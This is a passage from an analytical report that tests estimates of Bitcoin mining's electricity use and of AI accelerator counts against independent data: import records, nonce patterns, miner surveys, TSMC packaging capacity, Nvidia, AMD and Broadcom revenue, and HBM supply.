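1. US import records give the weight of the mining equipment that entered the country from March 2022 to March 2023.
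2. Four recent Canaan models give an average hash rate per kilogram, packaging included.
3. Multiplying the two gives 55.76 million TH/s of new capacity in the United States.
4. The country had about 37.8% of the world's hash rate. Dividing by that share gives 147.35 million TH/s of new capacity worldwide.
5. The network's average hash rate actually rose from 200.79 to 331.55 million TH/s, an increase of 130.76 million.

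The estimate is 13% above the observed rise. This is encouraging because the calculation does not use the observed rise as an input, and a wrong weight or national share could easily have made the estimate wrong by half. But this is only one comparison over one year, and it relies on several assumptions.

- **The imports were new machines.** An old machine adds weight but much less computing power. Canaan's sales support the assumption, since its two latest generations made up 99.2% of the hash rate it sold in 2021 and all of it in 2022.
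- **Canaan's machines resemble everyone else's.** Bitmain sells far more of them, and the test doesn't use its hash rate per kilogram.
- **The US share of new machines equalled its share of existing ones.** If the country received 42.6% of new machines, the estimate would match the observed rise exactly. If it received 33%, the estimate would be 29% too high. The 37.8% figure dates from January 2022, before the test period. Stoll, Klaaßen and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Impacts of Bitcoin Mining in the U.S.*, found evidence of at least 38% at the end of 2022, but for the United States and Canada together and only as a minimum.
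- **Machines started work soon after they arrived.** Some that arrived early in 2023 were probably not yet running in March. Others that arrived before the test period began must have started up during it.

The test also ignores the machines that miners retired. Imports measure the hash rate miners added, but the rise in total hash rate is additions minus retirements. If the import estimate were exactly right, miners would have retired 16.6 million TH/s during the year, about 8% of the hash rate at the start. Miners surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) expected to retire 11.1% in the second half of 2024 alone. At that pace for a full year, additions would have been about 175 million TH/s, and the import estimate would be 16% too low. The truth is probably between these two cases, because miners resell or reuse many of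 the machines they retire. The 13% is therefore what remains after errors partly offset each other, and the separate errors may well be larger.

### Machine types from mined blocks

Blocks hold some evidence about the machines that mined them. Each block records a number called a nonce, between 0 and 4,294,967,295, which the miner varied until a guess won. Most machines don't search this range evenly because of how their chips are designed, so each design leaves its own pattern in the winning nonces over many blocks. The data company Coin Metrics uses these patterns to estimate each machine model's share of the hash rate.

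For May 2023 this gave 13.4 GW, 16% below the Cambridge figure of 15.9 GW, as Helmy, Nuzzi and colleagues reported in *The Signal & the Nonce, Reimagined*. Most of the gap arises because the Cambridge figure adds 10% for cooling and other overhead. Coin Metrics only multiplies average efficiency by hash rate, according to extracts from the full paper in No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining*. Without the overhead, the gap is 7%. The Cambridge figure also predates the August 2023 revision, which lowered Cambridge's estimate for 2023 by 7%. With both corrections, Cambridge's figure is also 13.4 GW.

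Such an exact match is partly luck, since the 7% revision is an average for January to mid-August and Coin Metrics used manufacturers' efficiency figures without Cambridge's adjustments.

Results for individual mining machines show where weights based on age go wrong. The S9 came out in 2016 and remained detectable until shortly before the 2023 analysis, although the Cambridge weights drop a machine after five years. The much newer S17 disappeared quickly because a design flaw broke many units, and the S19 XP spread slowly at first because it was overpriced. Nonce patterns can reveal all of this, but they are unreliable for rare machines because a model with 1% of the hash rate wins only about ten blocks a week.

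The Cambridge researchers had already tried data of this kind in July 2021, when they added Coin Metrics' estimates for the S9 and its predecessor, the S7, to their index. They dropped the estimates in May 2022 because, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, these had probably come to overstate how many of the old machines were still running. The index then went back to equal shares until the 2023 revision. *The Signal and the Nonce Redux* (Helmy, 2020) had used an earlier form of the analysis to study the shift from S9s to S17s. That form relied heavily on timing, linking a new pattern to whichever machine had just come out. For the 2023 version, Coin Metrics collected data from the machines themselves.

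### Surveys of miners

Researchers can also ask miners which machines they run. In 2024, University of Cambridge researchers surveyed 49 companies that, by their account, together did 48% of the world's mining. Weighted by hash rate, the companies' machines averaged 28.2 J/TH in June of that year, compared with the 25.3 J/TH that the index had assumed.

Despite that difference, the survey total was 138.2 TWh a year and the index total was 137.4. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance takes this as a reason for confidence in both. But the survey total is just 28.2 J/TH multiplied by the hash rate, with nothing added for cooling, while the index adds its usual 10%. Adding 10% to the survey total gives 152 TWh, 11% above the index.

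The Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group, had run similar surveys in the two previous years.

| Date | Survey, J/TH | Index, J/TH | Index compared with survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 3% higher |
| June 2023 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 7% lower |
| June 2024 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 10% lower |

In April 2024, two months before the last of these surveys, the number of new bitcoins per block halved, which cut miners' income. The model drops old machines within weeks of a fall in income, but owners seem to take longer to unplug them. The index therefore probably runs too high when miners' income is high, as it did in 2021, and too low when income is low.

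The companies that answered are not typical. About three-quarters of the activity they reported was in the United States, and 41% of the companies were listed on a stock exchange. Larger companies in the survey tended to have more efficient machines. If the half of the network that didn't take part averaged 34 J/TH, the overall average would be about 31 J/TH, and total consumption would be 11% higher than the survey implies.

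A second survey covers slightly more than half of the hash rate. Its preliminary result is about 190 TWh a year as of December 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. That is an average of 21.7 GW, so an error of 10% would now be more than 2 GW.

### Counting mining sites in the United States

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) compared the index with a count of mining sites. The agency found 137 facilities through company reports, news articles and miners' letters to Congress. The 101 facilities whose maximum power was known totalled 10,275 megawatts. If they ran at 80% of that, they would use about 70 TWh a year.

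From the index, the EIA calculated that Bitcoin mining in the United States used between 25 and 91 TWh in 2023. The estimate from counting sites falls within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any reasonable estimate would. The index's central estimate, a stricter test, was 120 TWh for the world in 2023. The US share of 38% comes to 46 TWh, and the estimate from counting sites was more than 50% higher.

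Timing again explains much of this. The network grew quickly during 2023, and by the end of January 2024 the index stood at 19.0 GW. The US share would be 7.2 GW, and the count of sites gives 8.2 GW, which is 14% higher. If the sites ran at 70% of their maximum instead of 80%, the two figures would match. The EIA based its 80% on information from a few facilities and acknowledged that it lacked the data for a better figure. Its count also leaves out 36 known sites and includes some that mine other currencies.

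The EIA planned a compulsory survey that could have settled these questions. It was to collect monthly data from miners from February to July 2024, but several mining companies sued and the survey stopped, according to Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*. The Energy Mag reports that about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had already switched some of their power to AI and similar computing, so counts of sites may also become less useful for estimating Bitcoin's energy use.

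### The size of the remaining error

A careful estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use in a given year can reasonably be taken as accurate to within 10 to 20% either way. That range is much narrower than the Cambridge index's hypothetical bounds, which ran from 9.1 to 44.0 GW in January 2024. Most of the error comes from estimating the mix of mining machines in use rather than the hash rate.

Even this allowance may be too small, because hardly any of the evidence tests the 10% that Cambridge adds for cooling and other overhead. Nonce patterns and miners' reports of their machines' efficiency don't measure overhead, and the EIA's count of sites is too rough to check it. If the true overhead were 20%, consumption would be 9% higher than the index shows, even if the index's list of machines were perfect.

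## Counting accelerators from packaging capacity and sales revenue

Neumueller could check his import estimate for Bitcoin against the known growth of the hash rate. AI has no known total of that kind, so the best available test is to count the same chips twice, using different data. One count starts from the factory step that limited production, and the other from what customers paid. Both work best for chips sold on the open market, mainly Nvidia's and AMD's. These two companies supplied about 71% of the AI computing power sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to sales estimates in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia has also disclosed totals for its two main generations of chips, so both counts can be checked against those.

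### From packaging wafers to chips

Processors have improved faster than memory for decades, so a fast accelerator can spend much of its time waiting for data. Designers reduce the wait by putting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, the HBM stacks and the processor sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

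TSMC makes the interposers on silicon wafers 300 mm in diameter. The size of an accelerator's interposer determines how many fit on a wafer, and multiplying that by the number of wafers gives the number of accelerators.

Capacity only sets an upper limit on output. In his 2025 article in the journal *Joule*, de Vries-Gao treats capacity as a fair estimate of actual output for 2023 and 2024, because TSMC repeatedly told investors in those years that it could not meet demand for CoWoS. He counts Nvidia's Hopper chips for 2024 as follows.

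1. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity for the year at about 327,400 wafers.
2. They estimate that Nvidia used 48% of it, or 158,059 wafers before rounding the percentage.
3. Up to 43,000 of those wafers were for Blackwell chips, which need a newer version of the process. That leaves 115,059 for Hopper.
4. Each wafer yields 29 Hopper chips, which makes about 3.34 million.

The calculation assumes that every package works. This introduces little error, since analysts put the yield of the older process above 99%. The same method gives counts for the other Nvidia and AMD chips.

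| Chip | Year | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,337,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 |
| AMD MI200 series | 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 |
| AMD MI300 series | 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 |

Over the two years, Nvidia could have made about 4.14 million Hoppers.

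### Which inputs are analysts' guesses

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. It has confirmed that capacity more than doubled in 2024, which is consistent with the analysts' estimate of a 2.6-fold increase but too imprecise to confirm it. The figures for total wafers, each customer's share and the wafers set aside for Blackwell all come from analysts who rarely explain their methods.

The total for 2024 is probably the most reliable of these. Trade reports collected by Epoch AI put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. Assuming steady growth between the midpoints, the total for the year is about 324,000 wafers, 1% below the figure de Vries-Gao used. This agreement gives the total some support, though the analysts may have relied on the same sources.

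Nvidia's share is less certain. JP Morgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, 21% more than de Vries-Gao assumed. Subtracting the 43,000 wafers used for Blackwell leaves 149,000 for Hopper, enough for 4.32 million chips instead of 3.34 million. The Hopper count rises by nearly 30%, more than the wafer total, because both estimates subtract the same number of Blackwell wafers.

Comparing areas gives a rough check on the figure of 29 chips per wafer. A Hopper package holds an 814 mm² processor and up to six memory stacks of 121 mm² each, for a total of about 1,540 mm² of silicon. A 300 mm wafer has an area of roughly 70,700 mm². At 29 packages per wafer, the silicon would cover 63% of the area, and gaps, margins and the round edge would take up the rest.

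De Vries-Gao had earlier used a very different number, nine H100s per wafer, in Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, which he wrote. He based it on a news report. Nine chips would cover only 20% of the wafer, which is hard to believe of a process in such short supply. He also multiplied the highest monthly capacity reported for 2024 by twelve to get 480,000 wafers, although TSMC only approached that monthly rate at the end of the year.

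These two assumptions have opposite effects on the estimate. The earlier count used three times as many wafers for Hoppers as the later one, yet its 2024 total of 3.06 million Hoppers was only 8% lower. More than half of that total came directly from press reports of Nvidia's shipment plans, and wafers determined only the rest. A believable total is therefore poor evidence that the inputs are right.

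### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's quarterly compute revenue excludes networking equipment. The company's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 is mostly calendar 2024.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate months | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 2022 to January 2023 | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | February 2023 to January 2024 | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $102.3 billion |
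| 2026, first three quarters | February to October 2025 | $111.0 billion |

Epoch AI converts this revenue into chips with a formula that amounts to:

chips = compute revenue × hardware share × that chip's share of sales ÷ average price

Hardware makes up 95 to 99% of Nvidia's compute revenue, and the rest is software and cloud services. The split of revenue between chip types comes mostly from remarks on Nvidia's earnings calls.

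For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes an average price between $33,000 and $42,000 for the first Blackwell systems. Dividing the revenue by these prices gives 262,000 to 333,000 chips, or about 297,000 at a middle price of $37,000. Roughly two-thirds of the quarter fell in 2024, and Epoch AI lists 201,000 Blackwell chips for the last three months of that year.

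The revenue is audited, so nearly all the doubt lies in the price and the split.

Nvidia publishes no list price for the H100. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts generally estimated its price at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later the *Financial Times* quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. The same revenue corresponds to twice as many chips at $20,000 as at $40,000. Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. The 2024 range also covers the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory that probably cost about $4,000 more.

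**Servers.** Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue pays for other components. By one cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s sells for 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. If Nvidia had sold every H100 that way, dividing revenue by the price of a bare chip would have overcounted the chips by 38%. According to one estimate, complete servers brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023, which would reduce the error to around 6%.

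Blackwell chips are harder to price because most of them go into racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimates $3.2 to $3.5 million per rack and HSBC estimates $2.6 million, so the price per GPU could be from $36,000 to $49,000. Part of the rack price pays for internal network links, and Nvidia counts that part as networking revenue. Epoch AI allows for this in its range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, but describes the width of the range as "somewhat unprincipled".

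In 2024 Nvidia also sold the H20, a Hopper chip it designed for China to comply with US export rules. At Epoch AI's middle prices for that year, $1 billion buys about 35,000 H100s or 82,000 H20s. But an H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed at 8 bits, so 82,000 of them equal about 12,000 H100e. An analyst who assigns too much revenue to the H20 will therefore overestimate the number of chips and underestimate their total computing power.

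Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000.

### AMD's missing revenue figure

AMD's accelerator revenue itself has to be estimated, because the company reports its Instinct accelerators and ordinary server processors in one data-centre segment. AMD has said that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and passed $1 billion in a single quarter that spring. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the other quarters from those two figures. For the second quarter of 2025, it puts Instinct's share of the segment at 25 to 40%, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion. The high end is about 60% above the low end, even before uncertainty about chip prices is included. The price range for the MI325X, one of the chips on sale at the time, is $10,000 to $20,000, because AMD seems to have given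 large discounts when demand was weak.

For 2024, the estimates in Epoch AI's database add up to about 435,000 MI300-series chips. De Vries-Gao's packaging count gives 393,000, or 10% fewer, from 32,774 wafers at 12 chips each. JP Morgan's estimate of 45,000 wafers would give 540,000. The two methods roughly agree, but neither is precise enough for the agreement to be strong evidence that either is right. An error of 100,000 AMD chips would also have little effect on a world total, since an MI300X counts as only about 1.3 H100e.

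### Nvidia's disclosed totals

Epoch AI compared its model with the totals that Jensen Huang gave for sales through October 2025, excluding China.

| Generation | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | 8% higher |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | 15% lower |

The Hopper result is a weaker test than it looks, because Nvidia's figure helped to set the estimate it is used to check. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a coding error that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The corrected model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been before the correction. This was a sensible use of the best evidence on price.

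Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hoppers. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, too many to round down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million. Huang may have rounded the revenue down a long way, or the $126 billion may include servers and cheaper cards that he left out.

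The Blackwell comparison is more informative because the changelog mentions no similar adjustment to Blackwell prices. Huang counted 6 million pieces of processor silicon, while Epoch AI's count corresponds to 5.1 million, and rounding can't explain that gap.

The model may have undercounted Blackwells partly because it assigned some of their revenue to Hopper. The roughly 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8.6 billion. At the model's average Blackwell price of around $39,000, that revenue would add 220,000 Blackwells and close about half of the gap. For price alone to explain the gap, the average would have to be about $33,000, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the first Blackwell systems and well below its range for the upgraded version, the B300. A mixture of the two explanations seems most likely.

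The errors matter more for computing power than for chip counts, because one Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e. If Nvidia's totals are exact, the model overestimates Hopper computing power by 0.3 million H100e and underestimates Blackwell computing power by nearly 1.2 million, so its total is about 0.9 million H100e too low.

### Matching the packaging count to Nvidia's total

De Vries-Gao's 4.14 million Hoppers and Nvidia's 4 million are different sets of chips, though the totals are almost identical. His count ends in December 2024 and includes China, while Nvidia's runs ten months longer and excludes China.

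The two also count a chip at different times. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so it assigns two-thirds of the packaging to the quarter before the sale and one-third to the same quarter. Nvidia's total can be converted into the number of Hoppers packaged in 2023 and 2024 using that rule and the quarterly estimates in the sales database. The table scales down Epoch AI's H100 and H200 figures slightly so that they add up to Nvidia's 4 million.

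| Step | Million Hoppers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's total through October 2025, without China | 4.00 |
| Subtract sales from January to October 2025 | −0.66 |
| Add sales to China through 2024 | +1.08 |
| **Sold by the end of 2024** | **4.42** |
| Subtract chips packaged before 2023 | −0.08 |
| Add chips packaged in 2024 and sold in early 2025 | +0.45 |
| Add H20s packaged in 2024 that Nvidia could not sell | +0.31 |
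| **Packaged in 2023 and 2024** | **5.10** |

Nvidia was left with unsold H20s because the United States restricted their export in April 2025. It then wrote down $1.9 billion of stock, or 600,000 to 700,000 chips at the cost of making an H20. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about timing, a little under half of these chips had been packaged by the end of 2024.

On a like-for-like basis, the packaging count is about 19% too low. Much of the shortfall probably comes from 2023. De Vries-Gao assumed that Nvidia split that year's wafers equally between Hopper and the older Ampere generation, which gave 1.58 million chips in total. Epoch AI's sales figures, shifted eight weeks earlier, give a similar total of 1.65 million, but only 0.23 million of those are Ampere chips, compared with De Vries-Gao's 0.77 million. If Nvidia used only enough wafers for 0.23 million Ampere chips and the rest for Hopper,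 the Hopper count for the two years rises from 4.14 million to 4.7 million, which is 8% below the target.

JP Morgan's higher figure for Nvidia's wafers in 2024 would also raise the count. Combined with the corrected split for 2023, it gives 5.7 million, 12% above the target. The packaging method therefore comes within about 10% of the target when its inputs are good. However, choosing those inputs relied partly on the sales data, so the two methods are no longer fully independent.

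The sales data also suggest that De Vries-Gao's estimate for Blackwell was too low. He assumed seven chips per wafer, half of Morgan Stanley's estimate of 14, because a Blackwell GPU needs two pieces of processor silicon and TSMC was having trouble with the new process. This gave an estimate of 301,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that about 550,000 went through packaging that year, much closer to the 602,000 that Morgan Stanley's figure would give.

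### The count of 3.76 million

In June 2024 the trade publication HPCwire reported a study that counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023, nearly three times the 1.29 million that Epoch AI's estimates add up to. Greenpeace cites the HPCwire report for Nvidia's share of the market.

These can't be counts of the same thing, given the packaging figures. At 29 chips per wafer, 3.76 million accelerators would have needed about 130,000 CoWoS wafers. TSMC's whole capacity in 2023 was around 126,500 wafers, and Nvidia had 44% of it.

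Most of the 3.76 million must therefore have been GPUs that don't use CoWoS. Nvidia sells cheaper data-centre cards with ordinary memory for graphics, video and light AI work. Epoch AI leaves these cards out of its count, including the best known, the L40. Revenue leads to the same conclusion. Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2024 was $38.9 billion, or about $10,300 for each of the 3.76 million GPUs, which is roughly a third of what an H100 cost.

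The L40 can't account for the whole difference either. One analyst expected L40 sales of $2 to $3 billion in 2023, or about $1,000 for each of the extra 2.5 million GPUs. The study probably also included large numbers of smaller and older cards. Its total may be accurate for all data-centre GPUs, but multiplying it by the speed or power of an H100 would overstate Nvidia's AI computing for 2023 about threefold.

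### When memory becomes the limit

The packaging method works as an estimate only while packaging is the bottleneck, and packaging stopped being the bottleneck in 2025. Epoch AI calculates how much CoWoS capacity and HBM the estimated sales of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon would have required, allowing for unsold stock, and compares the result with the total supply.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM supply |
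|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC expanded its packaging lines quickly from the spring of 2025, while each new accelerator needed more memory than the last. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288. Multiplying CoWoS capacity by chips per wafer for late 2025 would overstate these four companies' output by up to a fifth. Other chip designers used part of the remaining 16% of capacity and part probably stood idle, but the data don't show the split.

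Memory can take over as the check. The calculation has the same form, with dollars in place of wafers:

HBM needed = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

At $15 per gigabyte, a B300 carries about $4,300 of HBM. The memory maker Micron estimated the world HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025, and the four companies' estimated output accounts for around 90% of that. The remaining $3.5 billion would pay for the memory in roughly 800,000 more B300s. If Epoch AI had missed several million large accelerators, memory makers would have had to sell far more HBM than they reported.

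This limit is looser than it seems, because HBM prices range from about $10 to $20 per gigabyte depending on the generation, and because companies buy memory in advance and store it. The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones, and the 97% for late 2025 depends heavily on guesses about Nvidia's inventory that January.

The check also requires a split between H100s and H200s, because an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and Nvidia has never published separate sales for the two chips. Epoch AI bases its split on six data points, one of which comes from an export rule. In January 2026 the United States limited H200 exports to China to half the number sold domestically. Bloomberg reported that China could receive up to 1 million, which implies about 2 million sold in the United States.

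Data on HBM supply have already revealed purchases that don't appear in chip sales. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, went to none of the four companies. US limits on HBM exports to China took effect at the end of that December, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies during the month. At 16 gigabytes per stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, those stacks would have cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion, more than half of the unexplained amount. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

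The supply of advanced processor wafers is too large to set a useful limit on estimates of AI accelerator production. Accelerators took only about 10% of it in 2025, so production could have doubled and still used only about 20%. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 12%, from March 2026, leads to the same conclusion.

### The world total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative global sales at more than 15 million H100e, using data that mostly ended in October or November 2025. Full-year data raised the total through the end of December to about 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025.

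These totals cover chips sold, including custom and Chinese designs, and some of the chips were not yet running. They exclude finished chips that manufacturers had not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. Together with the written-down H20s, these would add 0.8 million H100e, or 4% of the total.

In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it published a lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, at which new capacity doubles every nine months instead of every seven. Much of the drop comes from the later starting date, which leaves out 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold in the rush for H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and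 may only reflect the wait for Rubin chips, from which Nvidia had booked no revenue by July 2026.

The figure of 20 million is now almost a year old, but we can roughly update it using the growth rate. The five largest sellers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, the industry sold about 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all previous years together. The total would have reached about 42 million by the end of September and would pass 50 million by the end of December.

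One later estimate supports the extrapolation. Google's chips accounted for 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and growth at the general rate would have taken them to 1.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped 2 million that quarter. However, this comparison does not test the extrapolation for Nvidia. Broadcom's shipments had also doubled in that quarter, so they were well below the trend three months earlier.

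The projection isn't very sensitive to the growth rate over so short a period. The total for the end of September would be 39 million H100e at twofold growth a year and 44 million at threefold growth. Errors in the starting figures matter at least as much. For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's 90% range is about twice the bottom. Adding up many chips cancels some of the error only if the errors are unrelated. If Nvidia's average prices were 10% lower than the model assumes, every quarter's count of its chips would be 10% too low, and adding more quarters would not correct it.

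## Counting chips that companies design for themselves

Bitcoin analysts can work from a list of machines with published specifications, and analysts of AI compute can do almost the same for Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators. But Google and Amazon don't publish price lists or regular sales totals for their custom accelerators. Google's chips alone made up more than a fifth of the AI computing power that the five largest sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

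### The missing 43%

De Vries-Gao's packaging count covered only Nvidia and AMD, which used 57% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2023 and 2024. Most of the other 43% went to custom designs, mainly Google's TPUs. He found no dimensions or power ratings for these designs, so he could not count the chips from that 43%. Instead, he assumed that power is proportional to packaging capacity. The Nvidia and AMD chips have a combined TDP of 3.8 GW, and dividing by 0.57 gives 6.7 GW for all accelerators.

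This scaling assumes that all the remaining wafers went into AI accelerators, and that the chips from each wafer draw as much power as those from an average Nvidia or AMD wafer, about 14.8 kilowatts. But power per wafer varies widely even in his data. The 29 Hoppers from one wafer draw 20.3 kilowatts at 700 watts each, while the 12 AMD MI300s from another draw 9.0 kilowatts at 750 watts each.

Later estimates of custom chips allow a rough check of de Vries-Gao's scaling. Epoch AI's quarterly figures from January 2026 include sales and power ratings for each TPU generation. Shifting the sales eight weeks earlier, to the time of packaging, gives about 1.1 GW for the TPUs packaged in 2023 and 2024. Amazon's Trainium2 chips add about 0.2 GW. Amazon also deployed up to a million older chips in 2024, which would add another 0.5 GW if each drew as much power as a Trainium2. The total is 1.3 to 1.8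 GW, less than the 2.9 GW that de Vries-Gao's scaling adds.

Nvidia may have used some of the missing wafers. With JP Morgan's higher figures for 2024, Nvidia and AMD together used 67% of capacity over the two years, leaving a third for everyone else.

### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. The US chip company Broadcom turns that into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue. The steps below cover Broadcom's fiscal year 2025, which ended on 2 November.

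1. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion, including network chips. Custom accelerators made up roughly 65% of it, according to the company's remarks to investors, or $13 billion.
2. Google accounted for around $12 billion of that. Analysts' estimates range from $11 to $13 billion.
3. A parts-cost model adds up the processor silicon, memory, packaging, circuit board and testing. For the TPU v6e, the most common model that year, the total is $1,600 to $1,900.
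4. Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, converts cost into price: price = cost ÷ (1 − margin).
5. Google's spending divided by the average price gives the number of chips.

Google's share was easier to estimate for 2024, when Broadcom's only other big customer for custom accelerators was Meta. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting this leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

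The margin is harder to pin down. Suppose Google spent the whole $12 billion on v6e chips that cost Broadcom $1,700 each.

| Broadcom's margin | Price per chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,400 | 3.53 million |
| 60% | $4,250 | 2.82 million |
| 65% | $4,857 | 2.47 million |
| 75% | $6,800 | 1.76 million |

If the true margin is 50% and an analyst assumes 60%, the chip count will be 20% too low, even if the revenue and costs are right. Epoch AI assumes a margin of 50 to 65%. The evidence comes mostly from Broadcom's own remarks. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, which were then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said they earned less than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and in early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50%.

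Epoch AI's full model, which includes several TPU generations, gives about 2.7 million chips for the fiscal year. Its prices for the older generations are close to those of an outside research firm. For the newer TPUv7, outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000, and Epoch AI uses $12,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more TPUv7 chips.

The mix of generations has little effect on the estimated number of chips but a large effect on their estimated computing power. A v6e costs 1.5 times as much as the v5e it replaced and has 4.7 times the rated speed. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its TPU model after experts advised that Google switches to new generations faster than it had assumed. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their computing power by 36%.

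### Trainium2 as a test

Nobody outside Google can check these TPU estimates directly, but Amazon disclosed a total for Trainium2 a month after Epoch AI published an estimate.

In January 2026, You and colleagues estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips from two data-centre campuses that Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic, one in Indiana and one in Mississippi. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, they estimated that the campuses held about 1.3 million of the chips. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which implies a total of 2.6 million, and settled on 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. A note in the database described Epoch AI as "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

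On 5 February Amazon said that 1.4 million of its own chips had "landed". Epoch AI replaced its estimate of about 2.5 million with Amazon's figure on 23 March, according to its change log. The earlier estimate had been too high, at about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

Two errors multiplied each other. The first was in the number of chips at Amazon's two campuses. You et al. put 1 million chips in Indiana, which was Amazon's target for the end of 2025, but by October Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000. Epoch AI later estimated that about 714,000 were running there in late December, and 320,000 in Mississippi. That makes about 1.03 million across both campuses, so the original total was 26% too high.

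The second error, in the campuses' share of all Trainium2s, was larger. If the campuses held 1.03 million out of 1.4 million, their share was 74%, not about half. Some of the evidence in the January document already suggested a high share. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s had grown by 150% in the quarter after the campuses came online, and SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user. The research firm Omdia's estimate of 1.3 million Amazon chips deployed in 2024 suggested a larger fleet elsewhere, but that figure combined Trainium2s with older and much weaker chips.

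Packaging data would have given a better answer. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used orders for CoWoS packaging to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2024 production was about a quarter of the 2025 level. Together these give a two-year total of about 1.4 million, the number Amazon later announced. You and your colleagues cited Morgan Stanley's forecast but thought it looked too low.

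Better inputs would have reduced the error but not removed it. When Epoch AI reran the calculation with the lower campus figures and a wider range of shares, it got 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is also uncertain, because "landed" could mean delivered or operating, and the company was probably referring to early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests allowing an error of about 10% for this.

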